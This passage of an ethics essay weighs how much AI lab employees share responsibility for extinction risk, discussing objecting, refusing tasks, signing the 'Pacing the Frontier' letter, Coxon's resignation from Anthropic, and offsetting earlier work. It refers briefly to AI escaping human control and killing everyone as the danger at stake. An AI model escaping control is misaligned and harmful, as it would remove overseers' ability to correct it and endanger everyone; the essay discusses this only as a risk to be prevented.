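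If Ana objected to a release but kept writing code for it, and the system then killed everyone, her code would still be one of the causes. Her objection would count in her favour because it might have reduced the chance of a release and, on Lepora and Goodin's list, would show that she shared less of the wrongdoers' purpose. But it would also remove any doubt that she knew of the danger.

She could refuse particular tasks instead. Suppose she declined to work on A's most dangerous training run and spent the time on A's customer database. If a colleague took over the run, the danger would stay the same, but she would no longer be building that system. People who care about participation would see this as an improvement. People who count only the difference she makes would agree only if her refusal slowed A down or encouraged others to refuse.

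Staff have more influence when they object together. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand people urged the two companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the military's use of AI. None of them had to resign to do so. But such letters often fail. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it signed a Pentagon deal that, according to NDTV, allowed "killer drones".

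### Signing "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,224 employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It warned of "a real risk" that AI would improve too fast for people to understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow progress deliberately. It did not ask for a slowdown now, although NDTV describes it as a call for one.

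According to a count that the blogger thezvi relays in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 546 of Anthropic's 5,567 staff (9.8%) had signed the letter by that evening, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI, thought the letter was too gentle. The letter opened by saying that AI could create a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge's chance of disaster was 2% to 20% or above 90%, somebody would close the bridge immediately. thezvi agreed that the letter understated the danger but thought a blunter one would have attracted fewer and less important signatories.

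Signing does little to reduce an engineer's own responsibility if she goes back to the same work that afternoon. She gave up little by signing, since her employer had endorsed the letter. She has also now said in public that AI might escape human control, so she can't later claim that nobody told her. But the letter could still be worth signing. If governments did build a way to slow the whole industry, each signature would have contributed a little to something no engineer could achieve by resigning.

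A chief executive who signs an appeal for a government to slow every AI company is in a different position from signatories who don't run one, because he can already slow his own company.

### Resigning

Coxon went further than signing a letter and resigned from Anthropic. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had been there for only four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but he worried that pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. If the harm is extinction, only a resignation over what a company is expected to do can come in time.

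Coxon objected to the decision itself as well as to how carefully anyone carried it out. In his thread, he called entering the "endgame" of AI development "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack", as Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026) reports. Carlsmith also thinks no private company should take this gamble. The two men held much the same view of the industry but drew opposite conclusions about where to work, perhaps partly because of their jobs. Coxon trained new models, so he could reduce the danger by stopping, if nobody fully replaced him. Carlsmith had gone to Anthropic to influence how its model behaves, and he would lose that influence if he left.

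Coxon accepted that his resignation alone wouldn't slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Its main effect came from what he said when he left. Fortune points out that more senior people had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, but far fewer people had been listening. Coxon also asked his former colleagues to use the moment to "call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). A safety researcher who resigns silently might do more harm than good, since the company loses her work and nobody learns why she left. For a capabilities researcher, even a silent resignation at least ends her own part in the project.

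### Making up for earlier work

Suppose Ana works at A for three years, and her work adds 81 in a million to the risk of extinction. She then resigns and campaigns for safety rules that reduce the risk by 100 in a million. The risk is now 19 in a million lower than if she had never worked on AI or campaigned. If she could have campaigned from the beginning instead of working at A, it would be 100 in a million lower.

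Whether this makes up for the three years depends on how good deeds offset bad ones. A man who poisons a village well and then pays for a hospital in another country has done some good, but the villagers can still complain. If he cleans the well before anyone drinks from it, they have much less to complain about. Ana's campaign is more like cleaning the well, because it protects the same 8 billion people she endangered, from the same disaster, before it happens.

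Even if the campaign succeeds, she exposed people to a danger for three years without asking them, and she can't undo that by reducing the danger later. A also still has her code. If A's system kills everyone despite the new rules, and her code is in it, she will be one of the causes of the extinction, even though she tried to prevent it. Most people would blame her less than a colleague who stayed and did nothing.

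Planning to do good later does not give someone permission to do harm now. An engineer who joins A meaning to get rich, leave and give the money to safety research adds to the risk today for a benefit that may never arrive. She may come to like her salary, the money may achieve little, or she may run out of time. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Coxon's colleagues have described the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity". If they are right, someone who plans to spend five years at A before making up for it could be three years too late.
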